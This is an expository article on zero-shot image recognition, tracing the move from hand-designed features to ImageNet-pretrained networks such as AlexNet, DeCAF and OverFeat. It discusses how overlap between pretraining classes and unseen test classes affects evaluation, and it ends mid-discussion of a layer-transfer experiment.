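# ImageNet-trained convolutional networks as the source of visual features for zero-shot learning

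## Zero-shot learning and the part played by image features

Zero-shot learning is the task of recognising classes without any labelled training images of them. An ordinary image classifier trained on photographs labelled "horse" and "dolphin" can only assign a new photograph to one of those two classes. A zero-shot classifier can also assign it to other classes, given descriptions of them. For example, a system trained on pictures of horses and tigers but not zebras may still identify a zebra correctly from a description that includes hooves and stripes.

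Zero-shot learning is appealing mostly for practical reasons, since labelled photographs cost money and may not exist for rare things. In *On the Element-Wise Representation and Reasoning in Zero-Shot Image Recognition*, Guo, Rao and colleagues (2024) give the example of ImageNet, which holds about 14 million labelled photographs in 21,814 categories, while a conservative estimate puts the number of insect species alone at 3 million.

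A zero-shot learning system must first turn a photograph into numbers, called the image's features, using a procedure called a feature extractor. From about 2013, most work on zero-shot learning took its features from a convolutional network, a stack of small learned filters that pass over the image, already trained on a 1,000-class part of ImageNet. This practice followed such a network's win in the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest. The features were very good, but the network's labelled training images may have included classes that a zero-shot test treats as new. If they did, it is not obvious what the test measures.

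### Describing a class without pictures

In zero-shot learning, a model trains on labelled images of seen classes and must also recognise unseen classes, which appear only in the test. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) make this usual distinction in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*. The two groups are connected by side information, which describes classes without pictures. Attributes are the classic kind. They are nameable properties, such as "has stripes" or "has paws", with a value for every class. People have to fill in those values, so researchers also use word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015) also tried a third source, the place of a class in a hierarchy such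 as WordNet.

*Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) gave an early formal account of zero-shot learning. Its classifier predicts a set of properties from the input, then picks the class whose listed properties match best. In a toy example, the answers to five yes-or-no questions (furry? has a tail? breathes underwater? carnivorous? slow-moving?) represent "dog" as the point (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The experiments used brain scans of people thinking about 60 different words. With two words held out of training, the classifier matched a scan to the right one of the two 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

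Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, applied the idea to animal photographs. Their best-known method, Direct Attribute Prediction, trains one classifier per attribute and combines their outputs to predict the class. Its weakness is that it is trained to predict attributes, while the goal is to predict the class. Akata and colleagues compared it with a method that trains for the class directly. On bird photographs, Direct Attribute Prediction predicted attributes better (64.8% against 59.4%, where guessing gives 50%) but named the right species less often (12.3% against 26.9%).

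### The compatibility score

The method that won that comparison gives every pairing of an image x with a class y a score:

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is the list of features extracted from the image, and φ(y) is the description of the class, for instance one number per attribute. W is a matrix of weights that the system learns from images of the seen classes. Multiplying θ(x)ᵀ by W converts the image's features into a list as long as the class description, which can be read loosely as the attributes predicted for the image. Multiplying that list by φ(y) adds up the agreement between the prediction and the description to give the score F. The system computes F for every candidate class and picks the class with the highest score.

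Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose there are only two attributes, "has stripes" and "lives in water", and for some photograph θ(x)ᵀW comes out as (0.9, 0.1). The description of a zebra is (1, 0) and that of a dolphin is (0, 1). Then

F(x, zebra) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

F(x, dolphin) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

and the answer is "zebra". No zebra photograph went into W. The weights for stripes could have come from tigers, and the weights for water from seals and whales. W has no entry for any particular class, which is why adding a class takes nothing more than a new φ(y).

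If the example also included a striped fish with the description (1, 1), the fish would score 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, higher than the zebra, only because it has more attributes that add to its score. Scaling every description to the same length removes this advantage. The fish's description becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71), and its score falls to 0.71. Akata and colleagues found that this scaling raised accuracy on unseen animal classes from 44.9% to 48.5%.

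They learn W by ranking. The algorithm draws a training image with its correct class y, then draws wrong classes until it finds one, ȳ, whose score is above the correct score or less than 1 below it. It then adds a small multiple of θ(x)[φ(y) − φ(ȳ)]ᵀ to W, which raises the score of the right class relative to the wrong one, and repeats this over many images. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, a large comparison of methods, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) write five of the methods in the form θ(x)ᵀWφ(y). Three of the five rank classes this way and differ mainly in how they weight mistakes; the other two minimise squared errors. Other methods in the comparison modify the formula, for example by learning several matrices and using whichever gives the highest score. Sims, Mendes and Chalup (2024), in *A Benchmark of Generative Methods for Zero-Shot Environmental Sound Classification*, use the same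 three components for sound recordings.

### Features from a pretrained network

The formula takes θ as given, and in practice θ usually comes from a pretrained feature extractor, a network already trained on another, usually larger, dataset. The extractor is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the system learns W. Xian and colleagues used a frozen ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and about 1,000 images in each. They ran every photograph through it and kept 2,048 numbers from near the top of the network. With 85 attributes per class, W has 2,048 × 85 = 174,080 weights, the only weights the zero-shot method learns.

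Image features can greatly affect the accuracy of a zero-shot method. On photographs of scenes, Xian and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of 22.1% for Direct Attribute Prediction with its original hand-designed features. With ResNet features, the same method reached 38.9%. Starting from ImageNet-1K weights is still common. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) describes it as standard practice among recent methods built on vision transformers, a newer kind of network.

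Training a zero-shot system includes pretraining the frozen network as well as learning W, because the network's weights are set using labelled images. A hand-designed feature extractor, by contrast, has no training classes. If zebras were among the network's classes, pretraining has already separated zebra photographs from those of horses and other classes. W still has to connect the zebra features with the word "striped", so the leak does not give the answer outright, but the hard visual part of the task, distinguishing zebras from other animals, has already been learned from labelled zebras. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, the shorter conference version of the comparison, concluded that training the feature extractor is part of training the whole system, so its training classes must not include any of the unseen classes. The zebra of the worked example would not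 qualify as an unseen class, since zebra is an ImageNet-1K class. They also reported that common benchmarks broke this rule.

Sims and colleagues apply the rule to sound, extending it to "any pre-training stage", and train their own audio network only on seen classes. In their view, word vectors do not break the rule even if the name of an unseen class occurs in the text, because the text contains no recordings. The names of the unseen classes may also be known in advance; without them, the problem becomes open-set recognition. The same logic applies to choosing a method's settings. Xian and colleagues object to tuning on the unseen test classes and reserve some of the seen classes for tuning instead.

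Researchers still invoke the rule that unseen classes must be excluded from training. In *ZeroDiff++*, Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026) complain that classifiers built on large image generators do not strictly ensure this. Guo and colleagues treat large models trained jointly on images and text as a separate setting.

### The benchmarks and how researchers score them

Most of the evidence on image features comes from five datasets with attributes for every class. The sizes below come from Xian and colleagues, who also replaced the standard split between seen and unseen classes with a new one that has the same number of unseen classes.

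| Benchmark | Content | Images | Classes | Unseen classes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA1 (Animals with Attributes) | animals | 30,475 | 50 | 10 | 85 |
| AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) | the same animals, new photographs | 37,322 | 50 | 10 | 85 |
| CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) | bird species | 11,788 | 200 | 50 | 312 |
| SUN | indoor and outdoor scenes | 14,340 | 717 | 72 | 102 |
| aPY (Attribute Pascal and Yahoo) | mixed objects | 15,339 | 32 | 12 | 64 |

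The attribute values for the animals derive from a psychology table of how strongly people associate 50 animals with 85 properties, which cover such things as colour, diet and habitat. For CUB, the attributes came from a bird field guide. Annotators marked them in each image, and averaging the marks gave a value for each species.

The photographs in AwA1 lacked a public licence, so ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) offered six sets of precomputed features instead. Researchers without the photographs could not extract features with newer networks, so ISTA (2017) created AwA2 from freely licensed photographs of the same 50 animals.

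The classes differ greatly in size. AwA2, for example, has 1,645 images of horses and 100 of moles. A system that got every horse right and every mole wrong would be correct on 94% of those 1,745 images despite failing on one of the two classes. Per-class accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of correct answers in each class, which here gives 50%. One method's reported accuracy of 84.7% on AwA1 was calculated per image, and Xian and colleagues put its per-class accuracy at 82.0%.

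A larger complication is that the original test uses only images from unseen classes and lets the system choose only among those classes. This restriction is unrealistic, since seen classes are often more common in ordinary use. In generalized zero-shot learning, test images come from both seen and unseen classes, and the system must choose among all of them. Chao and colleagues applied methods designed for the easier test to this setting. Their best method on AwA1 classified 73.4% of unseen-class images correctly when only unseen classes were possible answers. When seen classes were also allowed, that figure fell to 0.4%, while accuracy on the seen classes stayed at 81.0%.

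The method must have learned something about the unseen animals to reach 73.4%. The collapse occurred because the seen classes' scores were too high relative to those of the unseen classes, as training had never presented an unseen-class image as a counterexample to a seen class. Chao and colleagues subtract a constant from the seen classes' scores and vary it to trace a curve of seen against unseen accuracy. They prefer to measure performance by the area under that curve.

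Most later papers report a single number instead, the harmonic mean of seen accuracy s and unseen accuracy u:

H = 2su / (s + u)

One of the methods that Xian and colleagues tested on AwA2 had s = 90.5% and u = 10.0%. Its ordinary average is 50.25%, about the same as a system with 50% on both groups, although it gets nine in ten unseen-class images wrong. Its harmonic mean, H, is 2 × 90.5 × 10.0 / 100.5 = 18.0%, against 50% for the balanced system. Direct Attribute Prediction, with 84.7% on seen classes and 0.0% on unseen ones, has an H of zero. A drawback of H is that it depends on how a method balances seen and unseen classes but, unlike the curve, doesn't show that balance.

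Recent papers still follow these conventions. *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports H on AwA2, CUB and SUN, and *CAST* (2026) uses AwA2, CUB, aPY and a flower dataset.

ImageNet supplies the image features for the attribute benchmarks and is also a test bed for zero-shot learning. Xian and colleagues treat the classes of ImageNet-1K as seen and the remaining 20,000 or so as unseen, with word vectors as side information because attributes for all those classes do not exist. The network's training classes are the same as the seen classes, so this setup almost automatically satisfies the rule that pretraining must not include unseen classes, at least as far as class names go. The attribute benchmarks have their own class lists, which have to be checked against ImageNet's to ensure that the rule holds.

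## 2008 to 2012: Hand-designed features and the first zero-shot tests on ImageNet

Researchers posed the zero-shot problem before ImageNet existed. In an August 2006 talk, *Generalizing to a zero-data task*, Larochelle, Bengio and Courville asked how a system could generalise to a task with no training data. In 2008, Larochelle and colleagues followed it with a system that, according to Palatucci and colleagues, could predict classes of digits missing from its training set.

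Palatucci and colleagues asked in 2009 under what conditions this can work. Since their classifier picks the nearest match, it can get some properties wrong and still name the right class. How many depends on the class. An animal with a very unusual description leaves room for several mistakes, whereas a single mistake can swap two animals that differ in only one property. Suppose there are p yes-or-no properties and room for τ mistakes. Each property classifier then needs an error rate of at most τ/p, and a standard result in learning theory gives a number of training examples M that achieves this with probability 1 − δ:

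M ≥ (p/τ) [4 log(2/δ) + 8(d + 1) log(13p/τ)]

where d is the length of the input's feature list. To their knowledge this was the first formal guarantee for recognising untrained classes, but it is far too cautious to explain their own results. The brain-scan experiment used 500 measurements per scan. With d = 500, the formula asks for more than 10,000 examples even when τ is as large as it can be, and the experiment had 58 training words.

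The results depended heavily on the quality of the descriptions. The classifier reached the 80.9% accuracy on pairs of held-out words with descriptions based on people's answers to 218 questions, such as whether one can hold the object. With descriptions based on which words occur together in web text, it reached 69.7%. It also did much worse when words from its training set were possible answers. When it had to choose among all 60 words, 59 of which it had trained on, it picked the held-out word 12 times in 540, against 9 expected by chance. Palatucci and colleagues attributed this to a bias towards the training words, and the same bias appeared again on ImageNet.

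### Direct Attribute Prediction

Also in 2009, Lampert and colleagues trained the attribute classifiers of Direct Attribute Prediction on 40 kinds of animal and tested the method on ten others. For "has stripes", every training image of a striped animal is a positive example and every other training image is a negative one. Given a new image x, each classifier outputs a probability p(aₘ | x) that attribute m is present. The method then treats the attributes as independent and multiplies the probabilities. Rohrbach, Stark and colleagues (2010), in *What Helps Where*, write the score of an unseen class z as

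p(z | x) ∝ ∏ₘ ( p(aₘ | x) / p(aₘ) )^(aₘᶻ)

The exponent aₘᶻ is 1 if class z has attribute m and 0 if it does not. An exponent of 0 turns the factor into 1, so in this version only the attributes the class has affect its score. The divisor p(aₘ) is either the share of training classes with the attribute or 1/2. The method picks the unseen class with the highest score.

In an invented example, the classifiers give an image 0.8 for stripes, 0.7 for hooves and 0.1 for flippers, and every divisor is 1/2. A zebra, with stripes and hooves, scores 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24. A seal, with flippers only, scores 0.2. The independence assumption is false for animals because traits such as hooves and grazing tend to go together, so the product partly counts the same evidence twice.

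The method nevertheless classified 40.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten animals. An ordinary classifier trained on images of those animals reached 65.9%, according to a summary of Lampert's results. Indirect Attribute Prediction, which trains an ordinary classifier for the 40 seen animals and infers the attributes from its output, reached only 27.8% in the same experiments. Rohrbach and colleagues reproduced the main result, reaching 40.3% with the full 24,295 training images.

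All of these systems used the same six hand-designed features. One was a colour histogram. SIFT, a colour version of SIFT, and SURF describe small image patches by how brightness or colour changes across them. PHOG counts edge directions over finer and finer grids, and local self-similarity measures how much each patch resembles its surroundings.

Rohrbach and colleagues also tried to do without the human table of attributes. They estimated how strongly each animal is associated with each attribute from sources such as Wikipedia and web search hit counts. To save computing time, they used only 92 training images per class, which lowered the result with human attribute values to 34.7%. The best automatic substitute for those values reached 27.8%. A simpler method skipped attributes and scored an unseen animal using the classifiers of the five seen animals most related to it. With relatedness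 taken from image search hits, it reached 35.7%, slightly above the result with human attribute values.

### How ImageNet was built

ImageNet made possible a much larger test than one with ten animals. It takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonymous terms into synsets. Each synset, such as "pineapple, ananas", can serve as one image class. WordNet also links synsets by an is-a relation (a bell pepper is a pepper, and a pepper is a vegetable), which arranges the ImageNet classes in a hierarchy from general to specific.

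In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to fill most of WordNet's 80,000 synsets with an average of 500 to 1,000 clean, full-resolution images each. By the time of the paper, they had covered 5,247 synsets with 3.2 million images. They gathered candidate images from the internet and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check them. An earlier plan called for 10,000 images in each of 40,000 categories, with each image verified three times, which would have taken one person 19 years without a break at two images a second. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries filtered more than 160 million candidates, leaving the roughly 14 million images of the full collection.

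Russakovsky and Fei-Fei (2010) pointed out in *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets* that WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's hierarchy, arranges human-made objects by purpose and animals by evolutionary relation, so things in neighbouring synsets often look very different. For example, fig, pineapple, mango and kiwi are all directly under "edible fruit".

The first ImageNet recognition challenge, in 2010, used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet classes, with over 1.2 million images split into training, validation and test sets. Its class list is not identical to that of ImageNet-1K, which comes from the 2012 challenge.

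### Transfer to 200 unseen classes

Rohrbach, Stark and Schiele (2011), in *Evaluating Knowledge Transfer and Zero-Shot Learning in a Large-Scale Setting*, used the 2010 subset for a zero-shot test. They split the 1,000 classes at random into 800 seen and 200 unseen, trained on 1,005,761 images of the seen classes and tested on 30,000 images of the unseen classes. A random split makes the test somewhat easier, because an unseen class is often closely related to some of the 800 seen classes.

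They compared three ways of getting from seen to unseen classes. The hierarchy gives the most direct one. For each general synset, such as "pepper", they trained a classifier with all seen images below that synset as positive examples and the images outside it as negative ones. The score of an unseen class z is the average score of its ancestors, a set written H:

s(z | x) = (1/|H|) Σ s(y | x), summed over every ancestor y in H

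In their example, "solanaceous vegetable" (the nightshade family) divides into "potato", which includes French fries and mashed potato, and "pepper", which includes bell pepper, pimento and jalapeno. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the solanaceous classifier gives a photograph 0.7, the potato classifier 0.9 and the pepper classifier 0.1. Mashed potato scores (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8 and jalapeno (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. French fries also score 0.8. They have the same ancestors as mashed potato, so the two classes tie on every image, however good the classifiers are.

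Adding the classifiers of individual seen classes breaks such ties when images of every class are available. In the zero-shot test, an unseen class has no classifier of its own, so Rohrbach and colleagues used those of its seen neighbours, such as French fries for mashed potato, and bell pepper and pimento for jalapeno, though two unseen classes with the same parent would still tie. They tried the neighbours' classifiers alone, the ancestors' classifiers alone, and both together.

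The attribute method needed a list of attributes, and ImageNet did not have one. Rohrbach and colleagues extracted 811 parts from WordNet, such as "wheel", "leg" and "backrest", and used Wikipedia and web searches to estimate which classes have which parts. One kind of search counted hits for phrases like "the wheel of the car". They set a threshold that gave each class an average of about 24 parts, or 3% of the list. To train the classifier for "backrest", they used clear cases, with armchairs and wheelchairs among the positive examples and bikes and huskies among the negative ones. They left out doubtful cases such as shopping carts. A class's score is the average of its parts' scores rather than their product. In a trial with the ancestor classifiers, averaging had put the true class among the top five guesses for 28.4% of images, compared with 19.9% for multiplying.

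The remaining method, direct similarity, averages the classifiers of the five seen classes most related to the unseen one. It again uses Wikipedia and web searches to measure relatedness.

The table reports hit@1 and hit@5, the shares of test images whose true class is the system's top guess or among its top five. The system could choose only from the 200 unseen classes.

| Method | hit@5 | hit@1 |
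|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy: seen neighbours only | 27.2% | 8.7% |
| Hierarchy: ancestors only | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Hierarchy: ancestors and neighbours | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Part attributes, best single text source | 23.8% | 6.7% |
| Part attributes, all text sources | 29.7% | 9.6% |
| Direct similarity, best single text source | 30.7% | 10.3% |
| Direct similarity, all text sources | 33.4% | 11.6% |
| Guessing | 2.5% | 0.5% |

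Ancestors did better than neighbours even though the ancestor classifiers were fewer and less specific. With labelled images for all 1,000 classes, the order reversed. Ancestors alone gave a hit@5 of 28.7%, while ordinary classifiers, one per class, reached 62.4%. General classifiers are useful for a class without images, but they lose detail when images are available. Some ancestors were also much easier to recognise than others. "Flower", with 87 classes below it, separated well from everything else, whereas "fastener" covers things as different as buttons, knots and screws.

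The hierarchy's narrow lead over direct similarity is hard to attribute to the method itself, because people built the hierarchy by hand, while the other two methods got their descriptions automatically. The hierarchy and direct similarity were level at hit@1, and direct similarity's wrong guesses were on average slightly closer to the correct class in the hierarchy. The poor results for attributes are also weak evidence against attributes in general. All 811 attributes were parts, which left out colour, pattern and habitat, and the links between parts and classes taken from the text sources were often wrong.

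### When seen classes are possible answers

The 34.8% comes from a test that doesn't require the system to distinguish unseen classes from seen ones. Rohrbach and colleagues had noticed this limitation in 2010 with the animal photographs. When they added images of the training animals to the test set, the method based on the five most related animals got worse at identifying the unseen ones, while the methods based on general attributes were less affected. This makes sense because a leopard detector built largely from a tiger classifier will respond strongly to tigers.

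In 2012 Thomas Mensink and colleagues ran a test of the same design on ImageNet, with their own 800 seen and 200 unseen classes. Their method also relied on the WordNet hierarchy. Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *DeViSE*, give its hit@5 as 35.7% when only the 200 unseen classes were possible answers. When the system could choose among all 1,000, hit@5 fell to 1.9%. (Frome and colleagues' own system, which used a convolutional network and word vectors, scored 31.8% and 9.0%.)

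The longer list of classes explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Five random guesses include the right class 2.5% of the time among 200 classes and 0.5% of the time among 1,000, but Mensink's method fell from about 14 times chance to about four times chance. The images were the same, so most of the top five guesses must have been seen classes, much as in the later test by Chao and colleagues.

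### Features computed without class labels

In the 2011 test, Rohrbach and colleagues described each image with hand-designed features based on SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). For each small patch of an image, SIFT measures how sharply the brightness changes at every pixel and in which direction. It divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and, in each cell, adds up the strength of the changes in each of eight directions. It then rescales the resulting 128 numbers (4 × 4 × 8) to reduce the effect of lighting. A vertical stripe, for example, produces large values for left-to-right changes and small values for the rest. Rohrbach and colleagues used a version that also includes colour.

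An image yields hundreds or thousands of such patch descriptors, but a classifier needs one list of fixed length. The simplest solution is a codebook. A clustering algorithm takes descriptors from many images and finds, say, 1,000 typical ones. The system matches each patch of a new image to the nearest typical descriptor and counts the patches matched to each, which gives a list of 1,000 numbers.

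A Fisher vector keeps more detail. Its codebook is a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre μₖ, a spread σₖ and a weight wₖ. For an image with T patch descriptors xₜ, it records how far the descriptors lie from each centre on average:

gₖ = (1 / (T√wₖ)) Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ) / σₖ

where γₜ(k) is the degree to which patch t belongs to cluster k. A second set of numbers records whether the image's descriptors are more or less spread out than the cluster. If there are 256 clusters and each descriptor has been compressed to 64 numbers, the result has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers, which is the length of the Fisher vectors in the 2011 test. Rohrbach and colleagues combined these with another codebook method that repeats the coding in separate regions of the image, for a total of 53,768 numbers.

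Neither SIFT nor the codebooks use class labels. SIFT is a fixed calculation, and the clustering algorithm that builds the codebooks uses only patch descriptors. If its images included zebras, it might place a cluster near stripe-like patches, but it would have no information that those patches came from zebras or that zebras differ from horses. The system uses labels only to train its classifiers for attributes, ancestors or seen classes, and in the 800/200 test it trained them only on the 800 seen classes. There was therefore no labelled pretraining whose classes could overlap with the test classes.

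The unseen classes could still have had a much weaker influence on the features. Rohrbach and colleagues chose their features partly by how well those features had performed in the 2010 challenge, which scored them on all 1,000 classes, including the 200 later treated as unseen. But choosing among a handful of general-purpose codings can convey very little information about any particular class.

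Even then, better features improved accuracy substantially. With labelled images for all 1,000 classes, expanding the features from a codebook of 1,000 numbers to the full 53,768 raised hit@5 by 34 percentage points for ordinary classifiers, 29 for attributes and 21 for ancestors. The strongest entry in the 2010 challenge used 1,179,648 numbers per image and reached a hit@5 of 72%, ten points above the features in the 2011 test, but Rohrbach and colleagues judged it too slow for their purposes. Even with the shorter lists, training the 1,000 ordinary classifiers took about 20 hours on a 32-core machine.

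## 2012 to 2014: The ImageNet network becomes a general feature extractor

Within two years of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, researchers were using the inner layers of the winning network and similar networks as ready-made image features in place of SIFT and Fisher vectors.

### One image through AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the winning network, now known as AlexNet. The network has eight layers of learned weights: five convolutional layers, two hidden layers of 4,096 units each, and an output layer with one unit for each of the 1,000 classes.

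An image enters as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering an 11 × 11 patch in all three colours, which takes 363 weights. The network multiplies the values in a patch by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. After training, the patterns were edges and stripes of various widths and directions, and coloured blobs, so the first layer measures something quite similar to SIFT.

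The later layers combine these patterns. The second has 256 filters that each cover a 5 × 5 area of the first layer's maps. The third and fourth have 384 filters each and the fifth has 256, all covering 3 × 3 areas. After the first, second and fifth layers, the network shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts in the image. The last of these reductions leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6 values, or 9,216 numbers.

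Each unit of the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of all 9,216 numbers, again replacing negative totals with zero. This layer alone has about 38 million of the network's 60 million weights. The second hidden layer does the same with the 4,096 outputs of the first. Finally, the output layer computes a score zₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

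Training adjusts the weights in all eight layers to raise the log of the probability given to the correct label. It took five to six days on two graphics cards, with about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. A network this large can easily memorise its training images, so Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on random crops and mirror images and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others.

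In the 2012 challenge, their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3% (a hit@5 of 84.7%). The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2%. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of them pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 categories. A single network trained only on the 1,000 challenge classes had an error of 18.2%, still far below the runner-up's. Its top guess was right for 59.3% of the validation images, which is low by current standards. The 40 classifiers sampled in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) range from 63.1% to 88.9%.

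### Taking features from the network

To turn AlexNet into a feature extractor, one removes the output layer, runs an image through the rest of the network and keeps the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer. These can serve as θ(x) in the compatibility score. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already examined what such activations capture by retrieving, for several test images, the training images with the closest activations. The retrieved images mostly showed the same kind of thing as the test image, such as dogs or elephants in a variety of poses, even though their pixels were very different.

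The reason lies in the simplicity of the output layer. If h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the score of class k is

zₖ = vₖ · h + bₖ

where vₖ is a list of 4,096 weights and bₖ is a constant. The network prefers "zebra" to "tiger" when

(v_zebra − v_tiger) · h + (b_zebra − b_tiger) > 0

This condition describes one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. The output layer cannot draw a curved boundary, so the seven layers beneath it have to move zebra images to one side and tiger images to the other. The same holds for every pair of classes. Training therefore pushes the last hidden layer to make the 1,000 classes linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can separate them.

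To separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes of animals and objects, the network must respond to features such as fur, wheels and stripes, which also distinguish many classes outside the 1,000. Using these features, a simple linear classifier can learn a new class from fairly few images.

The benefit is greater, however, for the classes the network trained on. The compatibility score θ(x)ᵀWφ(y) is also linear in the image features, and Wφ(zebra) is a list of 4,096 weights with the same role as v_zebra in the network's output layer. There may be no list of weights that picks out zebras well from hand-designed features, but one certainly exists for AlexNet's features, because training on labelled zebras produced it. A good list may also exist for giraffes, which are not among the 1,000 classes, but the network was not trained to produce one.

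### DeCAF

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested how well AlexNet's activations work on other datasets. They retrained AlexNet with slightly simpler image preparation and got a top-1 error of 42.9%, compared with 40.7% for the original single network. They then froze the weights and trained linear classifiers on the activations of layer 5, the last convolutional layer, and layers 6 and 7, the two fully connected hidden layers.

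Their main comparison used Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with 30 training images per class. They tried two linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between classes. They also tried dropout on the features of layers 6 and 7 while training the classifier.

| Classifier | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
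|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63.3% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Logistic regression with dropout | – | 86.1% | 85.7% |
| SVM | 77.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| SVM with dropout | – | 86.9% | 85.5% |

The best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed features, had reached 84.3%. DeCAF's lead was modest and nearly disappeared without dropout, but DeCAF needed only one kind of feature and a linear classifier. Donahue and colleagues pointed out that it also had a large advantage in data, since the earlier method didn't use an outside collection like ImageNet. With only one training image per class, DeCAF reached 33.0%.

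The gains were larger on the Caltech-UCSD birds dataset, whose photographs also make up the CUB zero-shot benchmark. Logistic regression on layer 6 activations classified 58.75% of the images correctly, against 56.78% for the best earlier method, which located parts of the bird. Another earlier system had reached 50.98% by locating parts and describing each with hand-designed features. When Donahue and colleagues kept its part locations but described the parts with layer 6 activations, accuracy rose to 64.96%.

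Scenes were a harder test, because ImageNet's labels name objects. On SUN-397, which has 397 kinds of scene such as abbeys, diners and stadiums, DeCAF reached about 40.9% accuracy, against 38.0% for a combination of many hand-designed features. DeCAF features also worked better when the camera changed. An SVM trained only on Amazon product photographs recognised 52.2% of objects in webcam pictures with DeCAF's layer 6 features, but 11.1% with SURF, one of the hand-designed features from the early zero-shot experiments.

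Donahue and colleagues also plotted ImageNet validation images in two dimensions, placing images with similar features close together, and coloured them by broad WordNet category. Images of the same category clustered together when the plot used layer 6 features, but not when it used first-layer features or two kinds of hand-designed features. Layer 6 features also separated indoor scenes from outdoor ones in SUN-397. The network's training had not included these broad categories and had treated the 1,000 classes as unrelated labels. Donahue and colleagues concluded that the features were "an excellent starting point for generalizing to unseen classes".

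They did not test that claim in the zero-shot sense. In their recognition tests, the classifiers were trained on labelled images of the classes they had to recognise, so it was acceptable if ImageNet also contained some of those classes. Overlap could make the features look more general than they were, but it did not give the classifiers any information they were not supposed to have.

Donahue and colleagues released their code and trained weights, so other researchers could compute the features without days of training. The software could process about 40 images a second on an ordinary eight-core computer without a graphics card.

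### Features off the shelf

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues ran a broader set of tests with OverFeat, another public network, which has a similar structure to AlexNet's and was trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took 4,096 activations from its first hidden layer, scaled each vector of activations to the same length and trained a linear SVM. In a second version, they added cropped and rotated copies of the images to the training set and also transformed the feature values. The table compares both versions with the best earlier result they listed that did not use a convolutional network.

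| Test | Best earlier result | OverFeat features | With added copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2007, 20 kinds of object | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| MIT-67, indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Oxford flowers, 102 kinds | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The figures for Pascal VOC are mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a system ranks images of each class above the rest; the others are percentages of correct answers averaged over classes. The plain features lost to the best specialised method on three of the four tests, and won on those three only after the additional processing. Still, the same simple method came close on all four tests, while the specialised methods often needed extra input such as marked bird parts or flowers cut out from their background. Razavian and colleagues argued that every new recognition method should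 have to beat "generic deep features + simple classifier".

Pascal VOC was the only test that the plain features won, and it was also the closest to ImageNet. Razavian and colleagues called the result unsurprising because "ImageNet is more-or-less a superset of Pascal VOC". The overlap was harmless in their experiment, but the Pascal objects also make up part of the zero-shot benchmark aPY.

The features also did well at detecting attributes. On a set of photographs of people, they beat specialised systems built around body parts on average. This was encouraging for zero-shot learning, where the same features would have to predict attributes of unseen classes.

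### Which layers transfer

Neither of these studies measured how much a feature extractor benefits from having trained on the target classes. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) came close in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network like AlexNet on each group. To test the third layer, for example, they copied the first three layers of network A, froze them, and trained five new layers on top to recognise the B classes. They repeated this for each number of copied layers from one to seven.

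As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B, which had been trained on the target classes. Freezing part of a network and retraining the rest can itself hurt performance, because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training and retraining may not restore that fit. The control shows how much of a loss comes from this.

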